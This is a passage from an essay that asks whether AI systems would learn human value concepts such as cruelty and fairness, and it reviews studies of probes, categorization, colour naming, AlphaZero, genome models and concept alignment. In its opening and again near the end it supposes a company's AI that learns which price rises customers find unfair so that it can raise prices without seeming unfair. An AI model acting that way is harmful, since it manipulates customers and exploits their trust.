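This is a good argument that an AI would represent and reason with value concepts, but not that they would motivate it. A company's AI might learn exactly which price rises customers consider unfair so that it can raise prices without seeming unfair. The argument also depends on how much of what the AI needs to predict is up to people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accurate concept of cruelty takes 10,000 bits to store and saves one bit each time the AI predicts a human reaction. If the AI predicts a million reactions, the concept saves a hundred times as many bits as it takes to store. If the AI runs a mine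 where machines do nearly all the work and predicts only 5,000 reactions, the concept takes more bits than it saves, and a cruder category, such as things people complain about, would do.

AIs without human interests would be more likely to keep some value concepts than others. If they dealt only with one another, they would still have a use for "cheat" but perhaps not for "cruel".

An AI could also store human value concepts, which would take few resources, or learn them again from books. Scholars can study what ancient Egyptians thought just without needing to predict how ancient Egyptians would behave. But a concept learned from old records stops changing when the records end, and nobody would be left to say how it applied to new cases. A powerful AI might also create many of those cases itself. A comment on the post *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* describes people creating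 new species of tree, or driving old ones to extinction, until the old concept no longer fits the existing trees well and people have to debate whether the new ones count. If an AI changed human life that much, "cruel" might need the same kind of debate, and the people able to hold it might have little influence over the outcome.

People are most likely to lose their influence over events if the AIs making the decisions don't care what people want, so the reply would fail when people most needed it to hold. An AI that cared how people fare would have a reason to keep learning about them even if they no longer affected anything else it wanted to predict.

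## What AI systems' categories look like so far

We can answer only part of the question by studying existing systems, because nobody has built a capable AI that never learned from people. Large language models are trained to predict text that people wrote, which favors learning human categories, including value concepts, more than almost any other kind of training does.

### Value concepts inside language models

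In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for ten concepts in six openly available language models, all much smaller than the leading systems. The concepts were equality, integrity, cooperation, courage, curiosity, discipline, individualism, patriotism, satiety and rest. They didn't test cruelty or fairness.

For each concept, another model, GPT-4o, wrote 400 sentences about the concept and 400 unrelated ones. It also rated every word in short explanations of these sentences from 0 to 6 for how strongly the word brought the concept to mind. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple formula for predicting a word's rating from the numbers inside a model as it reads the word. They applied the probes to stories about events. In one story, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. The word "curiosity" never appears, but a good probe for curiosity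 should still give the story a high score. In all six models, the probes scored stories about their own concept higher than stories about the other concepts.

The researchers also used the equality probe to change a model's behavior. When they shifted the numbers inside the model in the direction the probe responds to, the model became more likely to say that an event had to do with equality and to choose whichever of two actions fitted that value. So these models represent some value concepts, and the representations can affect their choices. The experiment doesn't show how much weight a model gives to equality without this intervention.

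The same intervention did not change the models' judgements about abstract descriptions of a value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. A more ordinary explanation is that the models were already nearly certain about the abstract descriptions, which left little room for change, whereas the researchers had removed the most clear-cut cases from the tests with events.

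GPT-4o wrote and rated most of the material, and three newer language models provided the outside check. The study therefore shows that several models trained on human writing agree with one another about what counts as courage or equality, but it doesn't show whether people would agree with them.

### Birds, furniture and the odd one out

The evidence about objects is better, because psychologists have been asking people to categorize them for decades. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used three classic studies from the 1970s, in which people rated how well 1,049 items fit 34 categories such as bird and furniture. They took the items' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, from more than 40 language models and grouped them with a standard method called k-means.

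The groups matched the human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at the layer where each did best. Size didn't help much. BERT, a 2018 language model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat some models a hundred times larger.

The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, so a model with a similar category should place "robin" closer to "bird". For most models, the correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2.

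Shani and colleagues also measured how efficiently each set of categories summarizes the items, by adding two quantities:

- Complexity is, as for colour words, how much information the category carries about the item.
- Distortion is how spread out the members of each group are, measured as the average squared distance from the group's centre.

The models' groups always had lower totals, and so better scores, than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep richer, less efficient categories.

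This conclusion is doubtful because k-means, which produced the models' groups, tries to make distortion as small as possible, so those groups were bound to do well on a score that includes distortion. The human studies contain ratings but no distances between items, so the distortion of the human categories presumably also had to be calculated from the models' embeddings. When Zaslavsky and colleagues measured similarity between colours as humans perceive it, human colour vocabularies came close to the theoretical limit of efficiency. Human categories for furniture might also look more efficient if somebody measured the distances between items as humans perceive them.

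In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues asked models which of three objects was the odd one out, instead of using embeddings. Given a cat, a dog and a spade, people usually pick the spade, and many such choices reveal which features matter to them. The researchers collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects from each of two models and compared them with a similar number from people. GPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and the people saw pictures. Both models are now several generations old.

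Du and colleagues used the choices to work out 66 numbers for each object, such as how closely it relates to food or animals. The table shows how well these numbers predicted each group's own choices, the best prediction possible given that answers vary, and how often an object could be correctly sorted into one of 18 categories using the numbers. Guessing would give 33 per cent for the choices and about 10 per cent for the categories.

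| Whose choices | Choices predicted | Best possible | Objects categorized correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 87.1% |

People's and models' choices reflected many of the same features, including those for animals, food, technology and transport. Some features appeared only in people's choices, and several of these were colours or shapes, such as red, white and tubular. Others appeared only in the models' choices, such as livestock, headwear and frozen treats. People sometimes grouped things by appearance when the models grouped them by use.

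The testing method also affects how human a model seems. Du and colleagues found that the similarities implied by one open model's choices correlated at 0.70 with human ones, but distances between its embeddings correlated at only 0.42. Shani and colleagues might therefore have found a better match on typicality if they had asked the models which birds are typical. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), LLaMA3-70B's internal representations helped to predict people's odd-one-out choices, but accuracy fell short of the roughly 68 per cent that agreement among people would allow.

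How closely a model's similarities match people's can depend heavily on how the model is questioned. An older study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), compared several ways of eliciting similarities. Similarities based on a model's lists of features accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in those based on people's lists. When the model instead rated pairs of objects directly, its ratings accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation in people's odd-one-out judgements.

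### Colour words without eyes

Colour is a harder test for a system that learns from text, because our colour categories depend partly on our eyes. In 2025 Nathaniel Imel and Noga Zaslavsky gave two language models a colour-naming task in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash named colours much as English speakers do, while Llama 3.3 used a simpler but still efficient vocabulary. The researchers then had the models learn random systems of invented colour words from examples, with each round's version used to teach the next. Over many rounds the systems became more efficient and more like those of real languages.

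In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 concepts with people's on many scales. The models' ratings were closest to people's on scales unrelated to the senses or movement, less close on sensory scales, and least close on scales about using the body. Models also trained on images were closer to people on the visual scales.

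Before these studies, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, had asked GPT models to judge how similar pairs of colours, sounds and other sensory stimuli were. The models' answers correlated with human judgements in all six modalities and reproduced the colour wheel, in which purple lies between red and blue. So a system could learn a good deal from text alone about how colours look to people, though apparently less about what it is like to ride a bicycle.

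### Learning from people who already had the categories

These results are weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that any capable learner would find our categories, because the systems learned from people who already had those categories. English writers use "bird", "red" and "cruel" in regular patterns, and a model has to learn those patterns to predict English, whether or not the categories would be useful to anyone else.

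A language model can apply Leviticus's division of animals into pure and impure to a camel or a heron, and presumably has an internal representation of it that a probe could find. That would not show that a learner who had never heard of Leviticus would draw the same line. Similarly, we would expect to find a representation of "cruel" in a language model whether cruelty is a natural abstraction or only a human concern that people write about.

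Some findings show how much of AI systems' resemblance to human categories comes from human data. Shani and colleagues found that Word2Vec, a 2013 method that learns mostly from which words appear near one another, matched human categories about as well as many modern language models. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) reported that language models organize concepts much as the knowledge base WikiData does, but people wrote both WikiData and the text the models learned from. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023) found that the data and training objective affected a network's match with human similarity judgements more than its architecture did. Networks trained on images together with text were among the closer matches.

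A network trained on human labels may not learn human categories, however. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that no human uses, such as patterns of texture in images that help to predict the right label. In one well-known case, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It could agree with people about most of the pictures while using a different category, much as "grue" agrees with "green" until 2030.

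### Chess without human games

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for human chess concepts in it, such as how much material each side has and how safe the king is. They found many of them, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Human players developed these concepts over centuries, so this is good evidence that two very different learners can arrive at the same categories.

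Lisa Schut and colleagues, whose study appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2025, searched AlphaZero's internal states for chess concepts that human players lack. They looked for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected, and kept a pattern only if a weaker program could learn it from examples and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions of the same kinds. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. There was no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but the grandmasters apparently learned something from AlphaZero, which had not been trained on human games.

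Chess players and AlphaZero, however, have the same goal and rules. King safety is a useful category for anyone who wants to win at chess, just as ashtrays are a useful category for anyone who provides for smokers. AlphaZero would have no use for a category of unsporting moves, such as those made to annoy an opponent who is short of time. AlphaZero's success supports the view that a shared purpose leads to shared categories, but it provides little evidence about learners whose purposes differ from ours.

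### A genome model and the tree of life

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its collaborators released in 2025, learned to predict the next letter in DNA by training on about nine trillion letters from organisms across the tree of life. Later that year, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, found that Evo 2's internal representations of bacterial species lay on a curved surface, and that distances along this surface closely matched how distantly related the species were.

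We should expect this because related organisms have similar DNA, so knowing which organisms are related helps a system predict DNA. The system has no comparable reason to group cod with sharks and leave out people, since that grouping is useful for cooking and fishing. If the result extends to vertebrates, a genome model should put a lungfish closer to a human than to a tuna. The Goodfire study covered only bacteria, so it didn't test this.

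Even Evo 2 had some human help. People chose which genomes to include in its training data, and part of that data included labels giving each organism's place in a standard classification. The result still has value because DNA contains plenty of evidence about descent, but the labels make it harder to say how much of the tree Evo 2 found by itself.

### Do different models converge?

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different learners will form similar summaries of the world. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that this is happening among AI systems, and that as models improve, their representations approach a single representation of reality. Their main measure was how much two models overlap in the items they represent as most similar to a given item. Larger language models overlapped more with image models, but the best score was only about 0.16 on a scale from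 0 to 1.

Some later work supports the claim. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's embeddings into another's without any matched examples to learn from, which would be impossible if the two sets of embeddings had nothing in common. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* also describes AI systems as appearing to converge as they learn from more data, but its experiments concern people, whose similarity judgements about pictures and about descriptions of them seem to share a structure.

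Other work weakens the case that models are converging. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that common measures of similarity between networks tend to rise simply because the networks get bigger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, although models were still similar in which items they represent as close neighbours. Shani and colleagues found lasting differences between types of language model, and Xu and colleagues found that models without vision differ from people on sensory matters.

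The recent evidence therefore supports a weaker claim, that models tend to agree about which things are most alike. That may be enough for them to share a category like "bird" but not one like "cruel", because two models could both place "cruel" next to "stern" and still disagree about which teachers are cruel. Most models also learn from overlapping text and pictures from the internet, so some of their agreement comes from their shared training data. For that reason, a match between Evo 2 and a biologist's family tree of species is more informative than a match between two chatbots.

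### Misreading people whose concepts differ

If an AI's categories differ from ours, it may misjudge what we want. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) describes someone who asks an AI to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The AI adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted bold shapes and less text. Neither reading of the request is mistaken. The paper proposes ways for a person and an AI to find and repair such differences while they work, much as two designers would by talking, but it offers these as a framework, not an experimental result.

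Somebody has to notice a difference in concepts before it can be repaired. The main formal treatment of the problem is an earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), which considers an observer who tries to infer what a person wants from what they do. Standard methods assume that the person understands their situation correctly and plans well. But someone standing in a bike lane may not know it is one, and an observer who ignores this might infer that they want a bicycle to hit them.

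Suppose the true rules of a situation are T, and the person plans with a simplified version, T̃. Rane and colleagues compare a learner that assumes the person is using T with one that takes T̃ into account. They use an earlier result to show that the difference in how well the two learners would do is at most

γ × R / (1 − γ)² × d

where R is the largest possible reward, d is the greatest mismatch between T and T̃, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the future counts. If γ is 0.9, the factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 90, and if γ is 0.99, it is 9,900. So a small misunderstanding can matter a great deal when the learner cares about the distant future. This is an upper limit, however. Ignoring a person's concepts *can* lead to large errors, but the formula doesn't show that it must.

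Rane and colleagues therefore ran simulations to see whether such errors occur. A simulated person had to reach one of two goals, pink or yellow, in each of three small mazes. Some blocks had notches that people could walk through, but this person thought the blocks were solid. The person preferred pink, but in two of the mazes could reach it only through a notch, so went to yellow. A program that considered only preferences confidently concluded that the person preferred yellow. A program that also considered whether the person knew about the notches inferred that the person preferred pink.

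The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people. In this difficult case, 70 per cent correctly inferred the person's preference, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the three easier ones. Their answers correlated more strongly with the program that considered understanding (0.97) than with the other program (0.76), but each correlation rests on only four cases. The instructions had warned participants that people might not be paying attention to the notches, so the experiment shows that people can take somebody else's concepts into account when they know to look for a difference, but not how often they do so unprompted.

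The concepts in the maze concern how the world works, but value concepts can cause the same kind of error. A Kalam hunter who has killed a cassowary keeps away from important crops for a month. An observer who didn't know about the taboo might infer that hunters dislike gardening. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. They mention young children who think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. A child and an adult could both want to share juice equally and still disagree about how to do it.

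An AI could avoid these mistakes by keeping a good model of our concepts alongside its own, but it still might not share our values. For example, the company's AI learns which price rises customers consider unfair, yet it might not value fairness itself.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have trained a capable learner without any human-made data and then tested it for value concepts. AlphaZero comes closest to such a learner, but chess contains little that a value concept could apply to.

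One version of the experiment would put many learning agents in a simulated world where they could trade, share, fight and help one another, with no human language or examples of human behaviour. Researchers would then look inside the agents for a category like "cheat", and check that it applied to new forms of cheating and was absent from an untrained network. They could also alter the representation, as Zhang and colleagues did, to see whether this changed whom the agents trusted. Human interests could still enter through the design, because someone would have to decide what the agents need and what counts as success. Finding a concept of fairness would prove little if the designers had rewarded sharing.

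That experiment would be a poor test for "cruel", since the agents might have nothing like pain. A second version would have a system predict what people do next by watching them without learning their words, perhaps in silent video of schools, markets and hospitals. If it came to put teasing, neglect and breaking a child's toy in one category, and a painful injection in another, that would be strong evidence that the first category can be found in human behaviour. Researchers could then give the system a goal unrelated to people and see whether it used the category only to predict them or whether the category also affected how it treated them.
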